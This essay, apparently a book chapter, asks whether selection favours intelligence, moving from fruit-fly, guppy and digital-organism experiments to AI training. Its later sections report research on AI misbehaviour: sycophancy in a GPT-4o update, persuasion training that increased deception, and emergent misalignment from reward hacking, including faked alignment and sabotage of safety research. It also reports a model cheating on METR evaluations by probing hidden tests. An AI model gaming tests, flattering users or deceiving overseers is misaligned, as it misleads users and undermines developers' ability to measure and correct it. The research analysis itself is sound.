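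Berke and colleagues simulated agents that saw 11 quantities of a resource in only two colours. Perception counted as accurate if all the smaller quantities had one colour and all the larger ones had the other. Agents could adapt their choices to the current task, but not how they saw the resource. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of possible tasks. Accurate perception was the most common kind at the end of 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five and 97% with 2,000.

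Accurate perception won in most simulations only once the number of tasks reached about 200. The result also depends on perception staying fixed. If an animal could see the world differently whenever its goal changed, it could use a separate distortion for each goal. Berke and colleagues say that psychologists still disagree about whether human perception can change in this way.

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a more general version. The loss from perceiving two states of the world as the same depends on the average squared difference in their value across all tasks. Suppose fresh and very salty pools are equally bad for the frog's eggs, but fresh pools are worth 10 for hunting and very salty ones are worth 0. If the frog spends a fifth of its time hunting, the average squared difference is 20. If it never hunts, the average is zero, and the frog loses nothing by confusing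 the pools.

On this account, selection preserves only the distinctions that an agent's tasks require. "Fitness beats truth" describes the special case of a single task. Dalla Riva also cites Anderson's 2015 objection that an animal perceiving its salt level only as "bad" can't tell whether it needs more salt or less.

This agrees well with the world-model theorem. A spam filter performs one task and can ignore nearly everything about the world. An LLM uses the same parameters for many kinds of requests, so training should favour accurate representations of whatever affects its scores. But instructions can change how an LLM processes its input, so its "perception" is probably less rigid than that of Berke and colleagues' agents.

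### Why our own existence proves little

Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however unlikely it was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom make this objection to the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. The objection also applies to a related argument people sometimes make, that evolution must tend towards intelligence because it produced us.

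Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in 100, or on only one in a trillion. If the universe is big enough, both cases would produce observers, all of them on planets where intelligence evolved. We therefore can't tell which case is true from finding ourselves on such a planet, just as we can't work out the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think we should favour theories on which there are more observers. The easier case would produce 10 billion times as many inhabited planets, so on their view our existence would be very strong evidence for it. How much we can learn from our existence therefore depends on an unresolved question about probability.

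Shulman and Bostrom look for better evidence in the timing of evolutionary events and in convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, though their last common ancestor was probably something like a flatworm. We could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would find them. Their existence suggests that intelligence like theirs is not especially hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

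The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's could still be extremely unlikely. That early ancestor may also have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and we might not be here if it hadn't. Researchers who run selection experiments exist whatever the result, so their experiments avoid this problem as long as they report the runs in which intelligence failed to evolve.

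## What experiments on selection for learning and brains found

Selection can make animals better learners within a few dozen generations, and biologists have measured some of the resulting disadvantages. Simulated organisms can evolve for many thousands of generations, which makes it easier to see why improvement stops.

### Flies that learned faster

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, set up conditions in which flies with good memories would leave more offspring. Each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of fruit jelly, one orange and one pineapple. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that the flies avoided. The researchers replaced both dishes with quinine-free ones after three hours and again after six. They bred the next generation only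 from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never contained quinine.

The fruit paired with quinine changed every generation, so an inborn preference for orange would help in one generation and hurt in the next. Within a generation, though, the first three hours were a reliable guide to the last three. Theory predicts that selection should favour learning under these conditions. Eight populations evolved under them, and eight control populations were treated the same way but without quinine.

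At the start, the quinine had no effect on where the flies laid their eggs after it was removed. From about the 15th generation, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had contained it. Mery and Kawecki estimate that by the 23rd generation, better learning gave them a 15% advantage in fitness over the controls under these conditions. Without training, the two groups showed the same preference for orange, so selection hadn't changed their inborn tastes. The selected flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment.

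Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, a thesis that reprints the study, reports that one 45-minute session with quinine was enough to change the selected flies' preferences. Control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. The selected flies still avoided the fruit three hours after training, whereas the controls had no detectable preference left after two. But after 315 minutes of training, both groups avoided the fruit equally well. Selection had made the flies learn faster and remember longer without raising the most they could learn in this task.

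Most of the improvement came in the first 20 generations. At the 46th generation, the selected flies responded to training no more strongly than those at the 23rd. An accident with insecticide had killed two populations and shrunk others, one of them to about 20 adults, and the researchers suspended selection for five generations while the survivors recovered. Mery and Kawecki think that the flies had lost genetic variation, which would limit further change through selection. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that learning still faster would have harmed the flies as much as it helped them.

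### What learning cost

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the selected populations competed less successfully than larvae from the controls. Mery interprets this as a genetic disadvantage of the ability to learn, which affects a fly even if it never learns anything. In another experiment, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies that lived in similar conditions with nothing to learn.

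The simple model in the previous section used a single number for the fitness lost to learning. Mery's results suggest splitting it into a loss from having the ability to learn, whether or not the animal uses it, and a further loss each time the animal learns. The second loss matters when the environment changes often within a lifetime, because the animal has to keep relearning. Mery suggests that very frequent change could therefore select against learning, even when the animal could keep up.

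The trade-off also appears when selection acts on traits other than learning. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) tested flies that had evolved longer lives and found that their ability to learn when young was almost 40% lower. The difference disappeared as the flies aged. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies whose ancestors had adapted to poor food also learned less well.

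Learning can also decline when animals need it less. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and choose among females. The biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced males into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations the flies had become worse at learning, according to The New York Times (2014). We can't tell from the decline alone whether learning had become a burden or selection had merely stopped preserving it.

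Better learning doesn't always have large drawbacks. Researchers bred wasps that lay their eggs in the pupae of other insects, selecting females that learned whether yellow or blue marked a place with pupae. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection*, all four selected lines learned better within ten generations, while four control lines showed no consistent change. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that the selected wasps lived as long as the controls, had similar fat reserves and produced as many eggs. Their learning ability gradually returned to normal when selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the other measurements didn't detect.

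The wasps and the flies may differ less than these results suggest. The researchers measured the wasps' lifespans in comfortable laboratory conditions, whereas the flies' larvae had to compete. An animal with plenty to eat may suffer little harm from using more energy.

Mery also found that learning ability improved even when the better fruit stayed the same in every generation, which the cost model doesn't obviously predict. An inborn preference for that fruit would avoid the drawbacks of learning, but it takes time to evolve, and learners have an advantage until then.

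Learning sped up the evolution of inborn preferences in some cases and slowed it down in others. Suppose one fly's inborn preference leads it to lay 60% of its eggs on the better fruit, and another's leads it to lay 50% there. If learning brings both flies up to 80%, the difference disappears and selection can no longer favour the better preference. If learning instead reinforces good first choices, it might raise the first fly to 90% and the second to 65%, which strengthens selection on the inborn preference. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation covers only the case where learning speeds up evolution.

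### Guppies with larger brains

Mery and Kawecki selected for the results of learning and then looked for disadvantages, while a team led by Alexander Kotrschal selected guppies for brain size and then tested whether they learned better. *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that brain size reflects a balance between the advantages of greater cognitive ability and the energy a larger brain uses.

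*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how researchers bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each of three populations of 75 pairs. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed at least twice first. They then compared each parent's brain with the size expected for its body length, and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains by that measure. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two kinds of line, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

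To test learning, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a tank and a card with four on the other, and always left food beside the same number. They later showed the cards without food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

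All six lines were bred for either large or small brains, so the experiment had no unselected guppies for comparison. It shows that large-brained guppies learned better than small-brained ones, but not that they learned better than ordinary guppies. Some of the difference could come from harm done by breeding for small brains.

Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, questioned whether the test measured learning ability. Small-brained fish may have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish may have been hungrier, had an inborn preference for one of the cards, or paid more attention to what they saw.

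Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that every fish had eaten every day, because the training food was their only food. In a separate test of 24 females, large-brained fish were no keener to feed than small-brained ones. The team had also shown the cards to untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference ($P=0.192$), whereas trained fish differed ($P=0.006$).

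The answer about feeding is good, but the one about preferences is weaker. A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no preference, and the fair test is whether training increased the difference between the lines. Further learning tests were a better way to resolve the question. In Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), *A larger brain confers a benefit*, large-brained males were faster than small-brained males at learning the way through a maze to a female. Neither food nor a preference for numbers can explain that result.

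Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal*, gave fish from the seventh generation a harder test. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. The researchers trained 96 females to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. Some animals get better at this with practice, as if they had learned that the colours swap.

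Large-brained and small-brained fish did not differ significantly in learning the first colour, although both groups were near the maximum by the end, at 98% and 93% correct respectively. After a switch, the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after the switch, which came two days after their last training session. Boussard and colleagues take these mistakes to mean that the large-brained fish remembered the old colour better.

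Neither group learned the rule. Performance got worse as the switches continued, and on the last day the large-brained fish were right 68% of the time and the small-brained ones 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 15% larger brain seems to have improved abilities that guppies already had without adding a more general strategy. Kotrschal also worked on this study, so a group with no stake in the original result still needs to test these lines.

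### Digital organisms and stepping stones

Animal experiments rarely last long enough to show whether selection can build an ability that was absent at the start. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves with random errors. The programs don't learn during their lives, so the experiment is about how complex abilities evolve. Intelligence would be an extreme example of such an ability.

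Each run started with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could copy themselves and do nothing else useful. A program that evolved the ability to perform a logic function ran faster and so copied itself sooner. Of the nine such functions, the simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. To perform EQU, a program must combine at least five of Avida's basic logic operations.

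Lenski and colleagues let each population evolve for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the original program and varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The drop from 46% to 34% was not quite statistically significant. EQU could still evolve when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, but it never evolved in 50 tries when only EQU earned a reward, so the true rate in that condition is probably below 6%. Too little exploration doesn't explain the failure, since these populations tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards.

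The researchers traced one successful population step by step. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed that ability. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. Selection had therefore assembled most of these instructions for simpler functions before any program could perform EQU.

The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simple function that had doubled the program's speed, and it more than halved the program's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied speed by 32, but destroyed another function worth a factor of four, so speed rose eightfold from these rewards alone. When the researchers undid the earlier, harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it, so a search that discarded every candidate worse than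 its parent would have missed those routes.

Critics might say that rewarding useful steps along the way rigged the result. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that the runs without them show what happens otherwise. This is a fair answer to doubts that complex abilities can evolve, but it doesn't show whether a natural environment, or a company's set of benchmarks, rewards the right steps.

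### Simulated brains in easy and hard worlds

Greater complexity could arise without selection favouring it. If brains start out very simple, random changes can hardly make them simpler, so average complexity may drift upwards. To separate drift from selection, *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) used Polyworld, Larry Yaeger's simulated ecosystem of agents with evolving neural networks. The study compared ordinary runs with runs that had no natural selection but the same population statistics. It measured the complexity of the networks' activity, which is high when the parts of a network do different things but still influence one another.

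Selection made the agents' brains more complex in some circumstances but not in others. Complexity levelled off, probably because the agents had become good enough for their world and a more complex brain no longer helped them survive or reproduce. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010) also links neural complexity in Polyworld to periods when the agents' behaviour was adapting to their environment.

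Brain complexity was a good sign of well-adapted behaviour when natural selection had produced it, but not when it rose at random or when a genetic algorithm selected for complexity itself. A designer who wants capable agents therefore can't just reward them for having complex brains.

Another group of simulations varied the difficulty of the task. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved "animats", simulated animals whose tiny brains connect sensors to motors, to find their way through mazes. They measured integrated information, roughly how much a network does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It matters here only as a measure of how a network is organised, though some neuroscientists consider it a measure of consciousness. *Consciousness*, an article by supporters of that view, reports that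 over 60,000 generations, better-adapted animats had more integrated information.

The minimum complexity an agent needs seems to rise with its fitness. *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* found this in animats that had to cross randomly generated mazes as quickly as possible. A minimum doesn't stop a badly adapted animat from having a complicated brain, which fits the results from Polyworld.

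*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* extended this work to environments of increasing complexity. Blocks of different sizes fell towards the animats, which had to catch some and avoid others. Animats evolved more complex networks when the task required more memory, according to Albantakis and Tononi's summary of the result in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015). Highly integrated networks also did better than networks made of separate modules, because they could fit more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. A limit on brain size can therefore favour a more integrated brain instead of a simpler one.

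*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* explains that complexity rises with the demands of the environment relative to what the animats can sense. An animat that sees everything it needs has less use for memory. The study also found significantly lower complexity in two set-ups where fitness didn't depend on interacting with others. This agrees with the earlier simulations in which social games selected for larger networks.

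### Why the improvements stopped

Selection raised learning ability or complexity in all of these systems under some conditions, but different things limited the rise.

| System | Criterion | Duration | Probable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | Eggs laid on the fruit without quinine | 51 generations | Lack of genetic variation, or cost |
| Guppies | Brain weight relative to body length | 7 generations | None reached |
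| Avida, with only EQU rewarded | Speed of copying | About 16,000 generations | Search |
| Polyworld | Survival and reproduction | Varied | Task |
| Animats catching blocks | Blocks caught or avoided | 30,000 generations or more | Task |

The guppies evolved larger brains despite drawbacks such as having fewer offspring, because the breeders chose parents by brain size and didn't make large-brained fish compete with small-brained ones. In a wild population, having fewer offspring would immediately put large-brained fish at a disadvantage.

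Researchers can find out which limit applies by changing one thing at a time. If the task is too easy, a harder one should restart improvement. If resources are the limit, extra food or less demanding computation should help. If neither helps, evolution may be unable to reach the next step, and rewarding partial progress or adding a new source of variation might help. Mery and Kawecki could have tested their explanation by crossing the selected flies with new wild ones, which would have restored genetic variation.

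### What carries over to AI

The Avida result applies most directly, because reinforcement learning on hard problems also fails without partial successes. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers at a time. In 99.2% of groups, every answer is wrong, so all eight earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. This is like rewarding EQU alone in Avida. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all eight answers right in 92% of groups and learns nothing from those groups either, which is like Polyworld after its agents have become good enough.

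Developers can escape both limits more easily than evolution can. They can start with easier problems, give credit for partial answers, and replace tasks the model has mastered. They also rarely start with a program as limited as Avida's first one. An LLM has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may have most of the parts for a new ability before reinforcement learning begins. A developer who runs out of useful variation can also add new data or change the model's design, whereas Mery and Kawecki's flies had only the genes that survived in their cages.

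The Avida runs also suggest why it might help to keep candidates that score worse than their parents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. They don't show how often the best route for an AI system involves a drop in score.

The trade-offs that biologists measured, such as smaller guts and fewer eggs, don't apply to AI models, and a developer can buy more computation for a larger model if the results justify it. But Mery's distinction between two kinds of selection does apply. In ordinary artificial selection, a breeder picks the animals with the best learning scores, whatever else is wrong with them. In the fly experiment, selection favoured better learning only if it led to more surviving offspring overall. A benchmark that counts only correct answers resembles the breeder's method, so it can favour a model that uses ten times the computation for a slightly better score. Customers who pay for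 that computation also weigh its price against the improvement. How far selection raises the intelligence of AI systems therefore depends partly on whether developers choose models by score or by what people will pay for.

These experiments support the claim that intelligence is useful as a means, at least where tasks are varied and improvement is achievable. They offer no evidence that selection makes a system value intelligence for its own sake. The flies evolved to learn better because those that remembered the quinine left more offspring, and the experiment could not show whether they valued learning itself or only edible fruit.

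Rewarding steps along the way has a drawback for AI that it didn't have in Avida. Avida's software checked every bit of a program's output, so a program could earn the reward for a simple function only by producing the right answer. An AI agent's partial progress is often harder to check. A developer may reward a plausible plan, a passed test or a report that a stage is complete, but the agent can earn any of these rewards without making progress.

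## What selecting for results does to honesty and restraint

Claiming to have finished a task takes less work than finishing it. Suppose two agents can each complete half their tasks. One admits its failures, while the other fakes a result whenever it fails, and the checker passes 60% of the fakes. The honest agent scores 50% and the dishonest one 80%. If both improve until they can complete 95% of the tasks, they score 95% and 98%, so selection favours faking much less.

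This gives some reason to hope that capability brings honesty, because an agent that can do the work has little need to cheat. But developers replace tasks once a model has mastered them. If harder tasks bring the honest success rate back down to 50%, faking again adds 30 points, or more if the agents have also become better at fooling the checker. Penalties can reverse this advantage. If each fake the checker catches cancels the credit for two completed tasks, the honest agent scores higher.

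The arithmetic covers only dishonesty that raises the score. Training for results could also change how a model behaves in situations that nobody scores.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small LLMs, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

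The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and posts about news articles. They had instructions to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source. Another LLM, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message.

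El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular message and trains the model to imitate the other one and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict each character's thoughts. This may help it learn which parts of a message worked.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o judged whether each sales pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number missing from the source. GPT-4o also looked for populist phrases, such as "take back", and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. People checked its judgements for accuracy.

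The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

These figures mix two kinds of percentage. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to how common it was before, and several start from very small bases. The results for text feedback show this:

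| Share of messages with each fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| New numbers in campaign speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| New numbers in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

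The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise in the share of Llama's pitches judged deceptive from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of those runs the figure was 2.54% both before and after training, so the result is too weak to show that training made Llama's pitches more deceptive. Qwen's social media result is much stronger. Its posts with new numbers rose from about 17 to 49, and the three runs gave similar counts. But Llama's posts with new numbers fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular.

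The abstract also combines results from different training runs. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales produced only 5.7% more misleading pitches, while the 14.0% increase came from a version that gained 5.9 points. The 4.9-point gain in votes also comes from Llama, but the abstract pairs it with increases from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from one run.

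El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Text feedback produced larger average gains with this audience in all three tasks. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading pitches rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but new numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

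People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the gains weren't limited to simulated customers, but it doesn't show that people fell for deception. The comparisons covered only 49 pairs of pitches, and at a rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading.

The deception that GPT-4o detected can't explain most of the gains in the simulations either. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives at most 3.1 of 7.5 points.

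Some of the new falsehoods may therefore be hitchhiking traits that came with a more vivid and specific style. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the source didn't mention the material. Another version said only that the case used "high-quality materials". The judge may have missed mild exaggerations like this that helped win customers.

Selection in this experiment was weak because the audience chose between only two messages and the models trained on the data once. A company that tested hundreds of variants on real customers would select much more strongly. Its customers could also return a disappointing product or warn others about it, which El and Zou's simulated customers could not.

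### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI selected an update to GPT-4o partly by real users' approval, then withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

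The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, but users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. The frank answer scores 0.1 higher overall if ratings make up 30% of the total reward, but 0.1 lower if they make up 50%, so a modest change in weights can reverse which answer selection favours.

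User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The results were good, and so were most other evaluations. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns.

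OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy that the thumbs-up data had encouraged, because both measured whether users liked the answers. Users can also rate an answer before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on users' immediate approval.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up data, so we don't know how much each change contributed. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

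OpenAI also corrected its bad choice. By the third day after the rollout began, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It restored the earlier version and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise.

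### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Sycophancy spread because users rewarded it. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, and it can include behaviour that earned no reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, which several of the same researchers reported in 2025. In that example, LLMs trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

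Those researchers had deliberately chosen bad examples for the models to imitate. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning could have a similar effect when it rewards cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that had flaws and gave them hints about how to exploit the flaws. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly elsewhere, pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

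Anthropic then told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated on the programming tasks, but the cheating didn't lead to broader misalignment. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Jose and Stastny report that it was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried.

Training rewarded the same cheating whether or not the model had permission, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that LLMs have learned from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together. Cheating against a developer's wishes fits a character who also deceives people in other ways, so training that strengthens the cheating may strengthen that character's other traits too. A model with permission to cheat can do so while still following instructions, much as a poker player can bluff without lying outside the game.

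Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong. A model could pass by making its program exit before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. As models learned to do this, they behaved worse in unrelated conversations and workplace scenarios. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse in this way. Models told "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated, but behaved about as well elsewhere as the models that never cheated.

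The two researchers also tried giving the model this idea in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

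The documents had already made the model worse on one of the tests before it learned to cheat, but excluding that test did not change the conclusion. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect its other behaviour.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit, so whether the method works may depend on the model or the tasks. It may also leave misalignment that ordinary tests don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such hidden misalignment after three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing bad training examples with good ones, and adding good examples afterwards.

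Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation seemed well behaved on standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them in a Python template.

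Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Models trained with it behaved well on standard questions, but instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so it may leave less of this hidden misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test it.

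A developer who selects models on standard questions could therefore keep one that misbehaves when a user's request resembles the training data. Selecting among Craig and Muir's hens posed the same problem, because differences in aggression didn't show when the hens lived alone. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, because they often remove misalignment from ordinary conversations and reduce it elsewhere.

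### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

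METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got very different results depending on how it treated attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. METR doesn't consider any of the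 three estimates robust.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. A developer who counted cheating as success would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to an honest model with a time horizon of 100 hours. Using the same scoring for rewards in training would also strengthen the cheating.

The model cheated in every attempt at several of the longer tasks, so METR had no data on them after discarding the cheating attempts. This fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, since cheating adds most to the score on tasks a model would otherwise fail. But METR tested a finished model, so its tests can't show that training for results caused the cheating. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

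OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including more frequent attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. In August 2026, METR found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

More capable models are safer in some ways. They misunderstand fewer instructions, make fewer mistakes, and are less likely to say something false out of ignorance. If most harm came from incompetence, selecting for capability would remove much of it.

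In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, measured how closely scores on safety tests follow capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capability score.

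They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score. The correlation is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if they put them in opposite orders. Capability had a correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well a model's answers match people's preferences. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these supposed tests of alignment were much like additional tests of capability.

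Ren and colleagues conclude that such safety tests mostly measure capability. They warn that a developer could train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. An optimist could read the same results as evidence that capable models also tend to be aligned. Ren and colleagues' reading is better supported on honesty, because people can prefer dishonest answers. Users in OpenAI's A/B test, for example, liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

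The correlations also don't isolate the effect of capability. Developers with enough money to train a capable model can also afford more safety training, which could raise both scores. And the models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 100 times that size, so a trend across them is weak evidence about the small differences between today's leading models.

Results from 2026 count against a general rule that honesty improves with capability. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on hard tasks less often than its predecessor but was more deceptive, and the late checkpoint of o3 broke its promises more often than the early one. These are all OpenAI models, and people are more likely to report a surprising failure than an uneventful improvement, so the results don't show how often honesty falls as capability rises.

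Some of the experiments also support the optimists. Llama's posts won more readers while introducing fewer new numbers. When Jose and Stastny removed the loopholes from their programming tasks, training no longer produced the broad misalignment that came with cheating. This suggests that the misalignment comes from rewarding successful cheating, rather than from rewarding results as such. But their training lasted only 24 steps, too few to show what long training on sound tasks would do.

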